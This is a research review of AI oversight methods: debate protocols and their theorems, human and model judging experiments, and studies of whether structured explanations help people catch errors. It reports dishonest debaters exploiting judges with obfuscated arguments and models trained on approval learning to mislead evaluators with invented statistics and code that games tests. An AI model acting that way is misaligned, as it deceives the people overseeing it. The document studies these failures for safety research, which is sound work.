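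Irving and colleagues use the theory of computation to show how much a weak judge could gain. Let the judge be a fast program H that looks at a question q and whatever the debaters say, and outputs 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". The right answer is "yes" in each case below if the condition holds:

- With no argument: H(q) = 1.
- With one argument x: there is an x for which H(q, x) = 1.
- With an argument and a reply: there is an x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

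More turns let a debate settle questions with more layers of "there is" and "for every". If the number of turns can grow moderately with the size of the question, perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A single argument without a reply can settle only problems in NP, the class whose "yes" answers a fast program can check. Most computer scientists believe that NP is much smaller than PSPACE.

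The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who always make the best move. The game is also mainly a training method. Irving and colleagues note that a trained model can give only its answer, so its user might not see any of the argument.

### Faults that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tried the game with people as both debaters and judges, on physics questions. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers found remedies for most of them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. The remedy, cross-examination, is to let the opponent question a copy of the debater that was saved when it made the statement and hasn't seen the rest of the debate.

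Researchers studying debate found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the faulty step. For example, RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes that nobody has published. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater arguing that it is prime can pick some number X, then claim that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above it. At least one claim must be false, but an honest opponent who could reliably identify a false one could also factor the number. The honest debater can only reply that there is a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest debater could also say about a sound proof.

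Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the honest proof looks very different from the dishonest one. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. A dishonest debater could build an argument by repeatedly choosing sub-claims that would probably be true if the answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. Eventually, either the debater was defending something true or the argument contained enough plausible false claims to support almost anything. The honest arguments were also long. Two had about 30 claims each before the debaters had written out half of the tree, and the judge often had to be 99% sure of a single claim to favour the honest side.

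In the tree of 10,000 claims, a judge who checks 100 of the lowest ones at random has a 1% chance of finding the one false claim. The other 99% of the time, the bad argument looks as good as a sound one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust only arguments in which a random search would find a flaw if the argument were bad, either because the argument is small or because it would take many flaws to overturn it. They believe that neither kind of argument can justify many important decisions.

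### Doubly-efficient debate

One way to make the honest debater's job easier is to write out the whole argument. In the main protocol of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), one model writes out every step, its opponent names a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For the tree of 10,000 claims, one model would write every claim and the other would check them all, but a person might read only one.

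If the full argument takes T steps, the honest debater needs computation roughly proportional to T log T, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however large T is.

People often disagree about a step, so a second theorem treats each judgement as a probability. For example, a model reviewing research on caffeine and learning leaves out a study and estimates that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in that study. If the opponent objects, people look at the study, and the model wins if about three quarters of them agree. The theorem assumes that small shifts in human judgement can't change the result much, so if every judgement's probability shifts by at most ε, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than Kε. The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate can raise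 that rate. The number of human judgements grows with K² but not with T.

A fixed number of judgements can still be large. Even with K = 1, the published protocol needs about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. The researchers presumably chose the constants to make the proof work, not to make the protocol practical.

Both theorems assume that the debaters can predict very accurately how people would judge any step, and that there is a complete argument patient people could check. In effect, the opponent gets every step spelled out, and only the human judge gets detail on request. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a model may reach an answer by a short route even when the version people could check is too long for it to write.

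### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues' 2025 protocol goes back to following one path down the tree, but no longer requires the opponent to find the fault. One model, the prover, breaks a claim into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, says how probable each one is. The prover then picks a sub-claim whose estimate looks wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that sub-claim down in turn. In each round the prover earns, on average,

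weight × direction × (new estimate − old estimate)

where the direction is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The new estimate is the probability of the claim that follows from the estimator's figures for its sub-claims, and in the last round a human judgement takes its place. The weight grows from round to round. The prover also earns more at the start if the estimator finds its answer probable, and the estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

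Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten sub-claims, one of them false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator can estimate that exactly one is false, with a 10% chance for each. The conclusion then fails, but the estimates for the nine true claims are off by only 0.1. The estimate for the false claim is badly off, but the prover can't find that claim, so the prover gains very little from that error.

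But a dishonest estimator can say the same about ten true claims. If the conclusion needs all ten, the honest prover can exploit only an error of 0.1, even though the estimator has wrongly rejected the whole argument. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires stability, which means that if each sub-answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρε chance of changing. ρ is 10 when the conclusion needs all ten claims. It is 4 when the conclusion needs a majority of studies and two thirds support it, because a critic would have to overturn a quarter of the supporting studies.

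For a tree with d levels and q sub-claims per claim, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things:

- **Completeness:** if the prover can answer every sub-claim correctly and its argument is stable, an honest prover's average payoff is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, however powerful the estimator is.
- **Soundness:** against any prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average payoff down to (the share of questions it answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small margin. This holds even if the prover's arguments are obfuscated or unstable.

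The difference in payoff determines how many debates developers must run before training gets a useful signal. If opponents challenge sub-claims at random, the number is about qᵈ, or 10,000 for the tree. Prover-estimator debate needs on the order of ρᵈ, which is 256 if ρ is 4 but still 10,000 if every claim is essential. Every claim is essential in most mathematical proofs, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving those to proof-checking programs.

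The estimator also has to do extra computation. The bound on it contains the factor q × 2³𐞥, where q is the number of sub-claims per claim. This factor is 128 for two sub-claims and about 11 billion for ten. The guarantees are also averages over many questions, so a judge may not see who is right in a particular debate. The main theorem in an early preprint was wrong because of how the preprint defined stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and they are co-authors of the July 2026 version.

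*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) questions whether developers can count on having two equally able models, one of them truthful. It gives protocols with a single prover, some of which work if a small fraction of wrong human judgements wouldn't change the result. An argument in which one claim decides the result doesn't meet this condition.

### How people and models judge debates

These theorems assume that the judge can recognise a good point. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns each, of at most 100 words per turn. About half of the people began with a false belief about the general topic.

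The comparison was "consultancy", in which one model argues for an assigned answer, which may be right or wrong, and responds to a judge's questions. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer before and after each procedure. The COVID-19 figures come from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025).

| Judges and topic | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People, science and technology (2026) | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |
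| People, COVID-19 claims (2025) | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, science and technology (2026) | 85% → 79% | 84% → 77% |

Debate helped people in both studies, but consultancy didn't. The gain in the first row slightly overstates the benefit of debate, because people who started at 41% would have risen to 50% just by guessing. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65%, but letting people discuss the debate with each other didn't help.

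Results for model judges varied widely. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Even so, debate may be useful in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Carro et al., 2026) presents what it calls the first evidence that debate training makes models less likely to exploit mistakes in their grading. In it, one model solves a problem, another criticises the solution and the first replies, with each turn limited to 150 words. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best, though success in all four fell as the supervised model grew stronger.

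Consultancy resembles how most users question a chatbot, so its poor results are evidence against giving detail on request when no opponent challenges the answers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier study in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. But researchers make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. A model that usually gives the answer best supported by the evidence available to it would mislead its questioners less often.

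Hearing from an opposing debater doesn't protect people from persuasive style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about who was guilty in four detective stories. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, fallacies, extra length or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's opinion. Verdicts moved towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. No single style had a statistically significant effect. The researchers had also kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary debates may mislead people less. People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, but each order occurred in only two of the stories, so a difference in the stories' difficulty may explain the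 gap.

Earlier experiments on debate seem to conflict, mainly because they differed in what information they gave judges and debaters. According to Carro and colleagues, Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates without full access to the source text didn't help judges answer questions about long passages. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a text the judge couldn't see, and debate beat consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the text from the judge and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, especially after the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) ran debates without hidden information, judges did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered directly. The successes with hidden texts may therefore show that debaters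 can bring out facts the judge lacks, which is easier than helping a judge follow difficult reasoning.

People may also struggle with the small judgements at the bottom of the tree. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

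### Explanations that unfold for one reader

Some designs let a single reader expand an explanation without any debate. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a prototype that turns a model's reasoning trace into a tree of topics. Readers can fold a branch into a summary, edit or delete a step, or ask for more steps beneath it. In a study, 16 participants reported understanding the reasoning better and feeling more in control of it than with a simpler editable display. The study used decisions that involve trade-offs, which often have no right answer, so these reports are not evidence that participants caught more mistakes.

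*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, which also shows an overview first and the original text on demand. Before designing it, the researchers asked nine experienced users to look for errors in a long trace. Some started with the model's plan, others with its main assumptions or results, and one looked for places where the model repeated itself. These differences support the claim that no fixed text suits every doubt, although nine people is a small sample.

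It is less clear how often readers would open the detail. Eight of the nine participants said they sometimes or often read reasoning traces, but the researchers had recruited them for their familiarity with such models. An early version of Hippo required readers to confirm every step, and people quickly lost patience with long chains.

Readers are also unlikely to open a step that looks right, even though it may contain a persuasive mistake. ReasonDiag therefore does some of the checking an opponent would do. It searches the web for evidence about factual claims, uses a logic program to test whether conclusions follow, and marks the steps that fail. It also marks factual claims for which it finds conflicting evidence or none, so the reader has to sort real errors from false alarms. The later version of Hippo stops only where a language model judges that the reader's input is needed, so a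 mistake the model doesn't detect can stay hidden in a collapsed step.

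## Does more detail help people catch errors?

People who see the right steps may not be able to use them to find a mistake, although all four views assume they can. In several experiments on AI explanations, people who saw an AI's reasons accepted its wrong answers more often than people who saw only the answer and how confident the AI was.

### Explanations that a person can verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone make a decision only if it lets them verify the AI's answer. In its main example, a person must decide whether to believe an AI's answer that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, the person has to trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws its path, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall. Drawing nine tenths of the path would probably help almost as much, because the person could easily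 finish it.

The example also shows how detail can fail to help. Suppose the question is which of three exits is nearest, and the AI draws a path to one of them. The person can confirm that the path is open, but not that the other exits are further away. Dividing the path into smaller segments would not change this. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help, although the person would still have to trust that each path was the shortest.

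An AI that people can verify is useful even if it is usually wrong. Suppose an AI is right 10% of the time, and the person checking it would be right 80% of the time without it. If the person can always tell when to accept the AI's answer, together they are right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of the time. A person who is right 50% of the time alone would improve to 55%.

Fok and Weld reviewed 29 results from earlier studies to see whether a person and an AI together did better than either did alone. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five cases, and the pair did better in all five. The pair also did better in three of the other 24 cases, but in those three it did so even without the explanations.

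This neat division is suspect because Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and the studies they were classifying had already published their results. Also, 18 of the 24 unhelpful explanations only showed which words or features had influenced the AI, so their failure is weak evidence about arguments written out in steps.

### Reasons that make people agree

One of the studies they reviewed, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), had 1,626 people judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answer logical reasoning questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other.

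On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Also highlighting the words behind the AI's answer didn't improve accuracy, which was 88%. On both the beer reviews and the law school questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects largely cancelled out.

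The book reviews were an exception, since explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that they therefore learned to rely on it less.

For the law school questions, the explanations were written arguments, which are closer to the justifications a language model gives. Only 2% of the participants whose comments the researchers analysed mentioned using these arguments to check the AI's answer. The researchers suggest that checking took too much effort.

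*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) used mazes to test the role of effort. The AI picked an exit, and the researchers could make the task harder by enlarging the maze. Highlighting the path made the AI's choice much easier to check. Fok and Weld list this as one of their five successes.

### The same steps in four layouts

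Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, kept the reasoning the same and changed how people saw it. They asked 125 students to judge solutions to grade-school maths problems, without a time limit. Each solution had between four and seven steps. Each student used one of four formats:

- plain text in paragraphs;
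- text that appeared one step at a time, with buttons for moving back and forth;
- lines of simplified program code;
- a diagram in which lines connected the given quantities to the results.

The last three were interactive. They also placed the problem and a summary of its figures beside the reasoning, and gave each quantity its own colour.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Average time |
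|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| One step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Program code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

People did significantly better with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text, both at reaching the right verdict and at finding the faulty step. The differences in time were too small to be reliable.

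However, nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong. Someone who called every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any format. The researchers wanted each student to see nine types of error, and thought that adding nine correct solutions would make the session too tiring.

With this mix, a format could raise scores just by making people more suspicious. Suppose readers of one format catch 72% of errors and wrongly reject 10% of correct solutions, while readers of another catch 90% of errors but wrongly reject half of the correct solutions. The table uses these invented figures.

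| Reader | Score when 90% of solutions are wrong | Score when 50% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 72%, wrongly rejects 10% | 74% | 81% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly rejects 50% | 86% | 70% |

The scores in the middle column are almost the same as those for plain text and the diagram, but the order reverses when half of the solutions are wrong.

The results for finding the faulty step are more convincing, because a student who only suspects an error still doesn't know where it is. A student guessing at random among four to seven steps would be right 14% to 25% of the time.

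The reported statistics also contain mistakes. Zhou and colleagues give the same test result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for verdicts, for finding the faulty step and for time. Three different measurements would almost never give identical results, so at least two of these are probably copying errors. The main finding doesn't depend on the repeated result, because the separate comparisons with plain text have their own figures. But one of those figures, a U of 300.8, is impossible as printed, because this statistic can only be a whole number or end in .5.

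One of the nine error types was a missing step. The paper's appendix reports no significant difference between the formats for this type or any other. But each student saw only one solution with a missing step, which gives about 31 judgments per format. A sample that small would usually miss even a difference as large as the overall gap of 12 percentage points. Because the interactive formats scored higher on most error types, Zhou and colleagues conclude that they help with errors in general. That may be true, but the study can't show whether any format helps people notice a missing step.

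### Six ways of writing a solution

In September 2026, Lim, Shin and Hong published *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, which found that more structure can make checking worse. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 140 questions in arithmetic, general knowledge and logic using six prompts. The researchers kept only the 27 questions that it answered correctly with all six, then put one error into some of the solutions.

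Fifty people took part. To test whether they could find errors, the researchers showed each person all six kinds of solution to one question, some correct and some not. The kinds were:

- a direct answer, from a prompt that did not ask for reasoning;
- plain steps, from a prompt to "think step by step";
- several separate attempts, with the most common answer chosen;
- a plan, followed by the work of carrying it out;
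- a series of smaller questions, answered in order;
- a general template for that type of problem, filled in for the case at hand.

The table's first column of figures shows how many of the 50 participants found each kind of solution most helpful overall; five had no preference. A false alarm means someone reported an error in a correct solution or said they couldn't tell. The last column includes only people who picked a particular step in a faulty solution.

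| Kind of solution | Preferred by | False alarms | Errors noticed | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) |
| Plain steps | 11 | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) |
| Several attempts | 0 | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) |
| Plan | 13 | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) |
| Smaller questions | 11 | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) |
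| Template | 7 | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) |

People noticed between 92% and 96% of the errors in every kind of solution, but they raised the fewest false alarms and were best at finding the faulty step when the solution used plain steps. They liked plans most but did much worse with them. None of the 12 people who found a faulty step in a plan named the right type of error, compared with 10 of 21 for plain steps. A possible reason is that a plan and its execution often state the same thing twice, which makes it harder to say where a mistake began.

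The difference in false alarms between plain steps and plans is only three judgments. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 42% of the time. The gap in finding the faulty step is much stronger evidence of a real difference, since chance alone would produce one that large only about 0.4% of the time. But that calculation treats every judgment as independent, and the researchers put errors into only six solutions of each kind, so one badly placed error could explain several of the misses.

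The design may also have made errors too easy to notice. Someone who had just read a correct solution to the same question could recognise a wrong one by comparing the two. Chatbot users rarely have a correct solution to compare against.

Participants also rated how likely they would be to verify each of the six kinds of solution before using it, from 1 for "definitely" to 5 for not at all. Direct answers averaged 1.84 and plans averaged 2.64, the highest of the six. The ratings suggest that people feel less need to check an answer that comes with an organised argument, but they don't show overreliance, because these solutions were all correct.

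### Why structure helped in one study and not the other

The diagram in Zhou and colleagues' study added structure by rearranging the same steps that other students read as plain text. The plan in Lim and colleagues' study also added structure, but it came from a different prompt and included extra sentences that people had to check. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their six kinds of solution differed in length, wording and level of detail. A clearer layout could therefore help people check an argument, while extra text about the argument could get in the way.

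Interactivity may also have helped. Zhou and colleagues' students could move through the reasoning at their own pace and use colour to match each number to the problem, while Lim and colleagues' participants read fixed text. But Zhou and colleagues didn't test a diagram without the buttons, colours and summary, so their study can't separate the diagram's effect from the effects of those features.

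The share of wrong solutions also affects the results. It was 90% in the first study and about 43% in the second (173 of 400 judgments). If structure makes readers more suspicious, the added suspicion would mostly count as success in the first study, but much of it would count as false alarms in the second. Each student in the first study saw only one correct solution, so there was little chance of detecting the problem that the second study found with plans.

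Even with plain text, people found the faulty step 66.1% of the time in the first study and 95.5% in the second. The second study's solutions were shorter, averaging fewer than four steps, and their only errors were wrong calculations and false premises. Plain text did so well in the second study that another format could hardly have improved on it.

None of the errors in the second study was a missing step, although people could choose "missing reasoning step" when describing an error. So neither study provides much evidence about skipped steps, the main concern of people who want every step spelled out.

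### Models trained to win approval

The errors in both studies came from researchers, not from a model that had learned what people fail to notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examined the danger that a model learns this. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model receives rewards for answers that people approve of. Human ratings are expensive, so developers usually train a second model to imitate them and use its scores as the reward.

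The researchers trained small models to write programs and to answer questions about long stories, giving an argument for each answer. They then gave people three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. The judges could consult the stories and run the programs. The table shows how often they accepted wrong work before and after the models were trained.

| Task | Source of the reward | Before | After |
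|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Imitates judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | Imitates general preferences between chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but their arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and their invented evidence more believable. In one case, a model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, and the person judging it wrote that the figures showed the answer was correct. The added detail made this argument worse for a checker who had three minutes and couldn't trace every figure back to the story.

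The programs changed in almost the opposite way. After training, the faulty ones had fewer helper functions (small named parts that each do one job) and more tangled logic. People found them hard to follow and relied more on running tests. On one problem, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote, but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. It was divided into clear parts, and the evaluator easily found the error in one of them. This suggests that dividing work into parts helps people check it, although the training also changed much else about the programs.

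These results may not apply well to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the model usually saw only the beginning of each story. In about 86% to 88% of cases, that part did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the story at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

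Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two story experiments with a newer model, full stories, and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they found no sign that the model was learning to exploit its reward. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. Access to the story therefore made a large difference. But the model did not learn to exploit its reward in this version either, so missing text can't fully explain the original result.

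The original researchers told Chandna and colleagues that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators don't have time to read long texts either. Chandna and colleagues reply that the paper never mentions this. They accept that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and question only how strongly this experiment shows that it happens in practice.

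They did not repeat the tests with people, so the original finding that people accepted more wrong answers from those particular models still stands. It is uncertain whether a developer who gave both models the full text would produce a model with the same effect. The dispute fits Fok and Weld's argument, with the reward model as the checker. The reward model couldn't verify anything without the story, so persuasive detail earned as much reward as accurate detail.

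### The experiment that is still missing

None of these studies varied only the number of steps. Bansal and colleagues compared giving people an explanation with giving them none, Zhou and colleagues changed the layout, and Lim and colleagues changed the whole text. The 45-second test of prover-verifier training compared models whose writing differed in many ways.

A direct test would give groups of people the same argument with the same error, divided into more or fewer steps. In the baker's problem, one group could read "16 × 12 = 182". Another could read "16 × 10 = 160", "16 × 2 = 32" and "160 + 32 = 182". The second version is also longer, so a third group should read a single step padded to the same length, such as "There are 16 trays, and each of them holds 12 rolls, so the trays hold 182 rolls altogether." If only the second group did better than the first, the finer steps would be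 responsible. If the third group did worse than the first, the extra length itself would be harmful.

Half of the solutions should be correct, and nobody should see the same problem twice. The researchers would need to report separately how often people accept wrong solutions and how often they reject right ones. They would also need about 350 judgments of wrong solutions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of errors caught. Lim and colleagues had between 24 and 27 for most of their formats.

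Skipped steps would need a separate comparison, because breaking an argument into smaller steps can change the error. The argument that the bags bring in $48 omits the two rolls left over from each tray. A more detailed version would have to either mention those rolls, which would correct the mistake, or falsely state that none were left over. The researchers could compare how often people notice the omission with how often they notice the false statement.

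The participants should also differ in how much they know and how much time they have. If spelling out every step is best, people should catch more errors as the steps become finer, whatever their expertise. If the best level of detail depends on the reader, the share of errors caught should rise and then fall as the steps become finer, and experts should do best with fewer steps than beginners.

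## Do more capable models write explanations that are easier to check?

A model that understands a subject better might explain it better. But a more capable model also needs fewer written steps to reach an answer, so it may leave out steps that its checkers need. The mistakes it still makes may also be the hardest to notice.

In spring 2026, Zhu and colleagues compared how well different models' justifications help a checker tell right answers from wrong ones, and Roytburg and colleagues compared how much a weaker model gains from reading part of different stronger models' reasoning traces. Neither study found that more accurate models generally did better.

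### Scoring a justification by the verdicts it leads to

If a model is right 90% of the time, a checker who accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time, without reading any of the justifications. Even a careful checker may reach the correct verdict without help from the justification, because the answer may have been easy to judge on its own.

Zhu and colleagues' score, v_bal, accounts for both problems. A checker judges each answer without its justification, and then a checker judges it with the justification. The researchers sort the answers into four cells by whether they are right and whether the first verdict was correct. In each cell, they count how often the second verdict was correct. The figures in the table are invented.

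| The answer is | Without the justification, the checker | Correct verdicts with the justification |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | accepted it | 0.60 |
| Wrong | rejected it | 0.80 |
| Right | rejected it | 0.70 |
| Right | accepted it | 0.95 |

The score is the plain average of the four:

v_bal = (0.60 + 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.95) / 4 = 0.7625

A checker that accepts everything gets 0, 0, 1 and 1, which averages 0.5. Rejecting everything also gives 0.5, as does repeating the first verdict regardless of the justification. If the same checker gives both verdicts, a score above 0.5 means that the justifications led it to reverse a larger share of its wrong first verdicts than of its right ones.

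Zhu and colleagues used three inexpensive commercial language models as checkers. The checkers could use up to 256 tokens of reasoning before judging an answer without its justification, but had to judge immediately when they saw the justification. The researchers chose this combination because it agreed best with people's verdicts. The two verdicts therefore differ in how much reasoning the checker could do as well as in what it read, though this was the same for every model they tested.

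### What training changed

Zhu and colleagues followed two small open models, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, through training. A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers then train it to imitate good answers, train it to favour the better answer in a pair, and make final adjustments before release. The table shows Tulu's results on grade-school maths. Each of the two middle columns averages two of the four cells.

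| Stage | Accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | v_bal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.4% | 80.0% | 67.5% | 0.737 |
| After imitation | 65.9% | 79.5% | 91.4% | 0.854 |
| After training on preferences | 82.2% | 71.3% | 93.3% | 0.823 |
| Released model | 88.2% | 74.3% | 93.6% | 0.839 |

In Zhu and colleagues' figures, v_bal rose at the imitation stage for both models on all four benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Their description of v_bal as changing little during training is true only of the later stages.

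Nearly all of that improvement was in accepting right answers. Training the base model into the released one raised the share of right answers accepted by 14 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. The change in the share of wrong answers caught ranged from −9 to +3 points.

Training on preferences may even have made errors harder to catch. Before this training, checkers who saw a justification caught 72% of the wrong grade-school answers that had fooled them without one. Afterwards, they caught 60%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training makes all of a model's responses more fluent, which removes cues that something is wrong.

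### Comparing weaker and stronger models

The researchers also compared seven finished models. The table gives their results on grade-school problems and on harder competition problems.

| Model | Grade-school accuracy | v_bal | Competition accuracy | v_bal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 75.4% | 0.760 | 32.9% | 0.765 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 77.9% | 0.804 | 46.5% | 0.764 |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 88.2% | 0.788 | 48.8% | 0.782 |
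| Grok-4 | 92.7% | 0.627 | 78.7% | 0.765 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.569 | 98.5% | 0.567 |
| Llama4-Maverick | 97.2% | 0.640 | 90.3% | 0.833 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.8% | 0.653 | 98.0% | 0.516 |

On the grade-school problems, the four most accurate models have the four lowest scores. When the checkers saw DeepSeek-V3's justifications, they accepted nearly all of its right answers, but rejected only 7% of the wrong answers they had accepted without a justification. They also rejected only 26% of the wrong answers they had rejected without one, so the justifications usually led them to change a correct verdict to an incorrect one.

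The pattern is less clear on the competition problems, where Llama4-Maverick has the best score and is also very accurate. Size doesn't explain the results either, since Qwen3-8B is about as small as the three weaker models.

These comparisons are weak evidence that better models write more misleading justifications. Zhu and colleagues sampled 200 questions per benchmark, so a model that is right 98% of the time gets only about four wrong. Those few questions may also be ones where any wrong answer would look plausible. To separate the effect of the writing from the effect of the question, a study would have to compare models that make the same mistake on the same question.

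The scores are also noisy. Tulu's released version scores 0.839 in the comparison of training stages but 0.788 in the comparison of models, even though the benchmark and the accuracy are the same in both.

### What made wrong answers easier to catch

If more capable models don't write justifications that are easier to check, a developer might rewrite the justifications afterwards. Zhu and colleagues tried several kinds of rewriting on responses from the three weaker models, without changing the final answers. The table shows the lowest and highest change in v_bal among the three models, in hundredths.

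| Rewriting | Competition maths | Grade-school maths | General knowledge (MMLU) | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered small steps | −1.0 to +3.0 | −4.7 to −1.7 | +0.2 to +3.7 | −1.4 to +2.2 |
| Shorter text | −1.7 to +2.0 | −8.0 to −5.8 | 0 to +4.3 | −1.1 to +2.6 |
| Comparison with other solutions | +2.4 to +6.1 | +2.7 to +8.3 | 0 to +3.6 | −6.9 to +0.7 |
| Outside fact-checking | not tried | not tried | +4.5 to +8.6 | +2.6 to +6.9 |

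The numbered version comes close to spelling out every step. The rewriting model had to put one calculation, claim or deduction in each step and state any that the original had skipped. This format made grade-school solutions harder for all three models to judge. However, the rewriting model was small, and when an answer was wrong, it had to present the faulty reasoning in neat steps without correcting it.

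In a related test, the researchers sampled five solutions from each model and picked the one with the most steps. This raised v_bal by 2.6 to 4.7 hundredths over a random choice on competition maths. On a harder general-knowledge benchmark, the change ranged from −1.5 to +2.7 hundredths.

Hedging didn't help much either. The researchers ranked responses by the model's confidence and rewrote the least confident ones to sound unsure. The gain was usually below 0.02, and hedging every response typically worked about as well as hedging only the least confident ones. The models' confidence was often a poor indicator of which responses were wrong.

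The two methods that worked added information the original text lacked. In "reflect-and-rephrase", the rewriter compares a solution with other attempts at the same problem and marks the doubtful steps. If one solution to the baker's problem gave 182 as the number of rolls on the trays and the others gave 192, the rewriter would flag that line for the checker. The method works less well for general knowledge, perhaps because facts are harder than calculations to test for consistency.

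In "oracle-rephrase", the rewriter lists the claims in a justification, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labels each one correct, incorrect or impossible to verify. The rewriter then adds a visible note beside each doubtful claim, so the stronger model has done much of the checking before the checker starts to read. This method is useful when a stronger model is available, but it can't help people check the strongest model.

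### Nineteen students

The checkers in these experiments were all language models, so Zhu and colleagues compared their verdicts with those of 19 undergraduates. The students judged answers to competition problems, eight without a justification and eight with. They had at most four minutes per answer and couldn't use scratch paper or a calculator.

The 19 students were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. The difference is about four verdicts out of roughly 150 in each condition, so it doesn't show that justifications did harm, but it suggests they helped these students little. All the students had passed a test of judging similar solutions, and many could probably work out the answers themselves.

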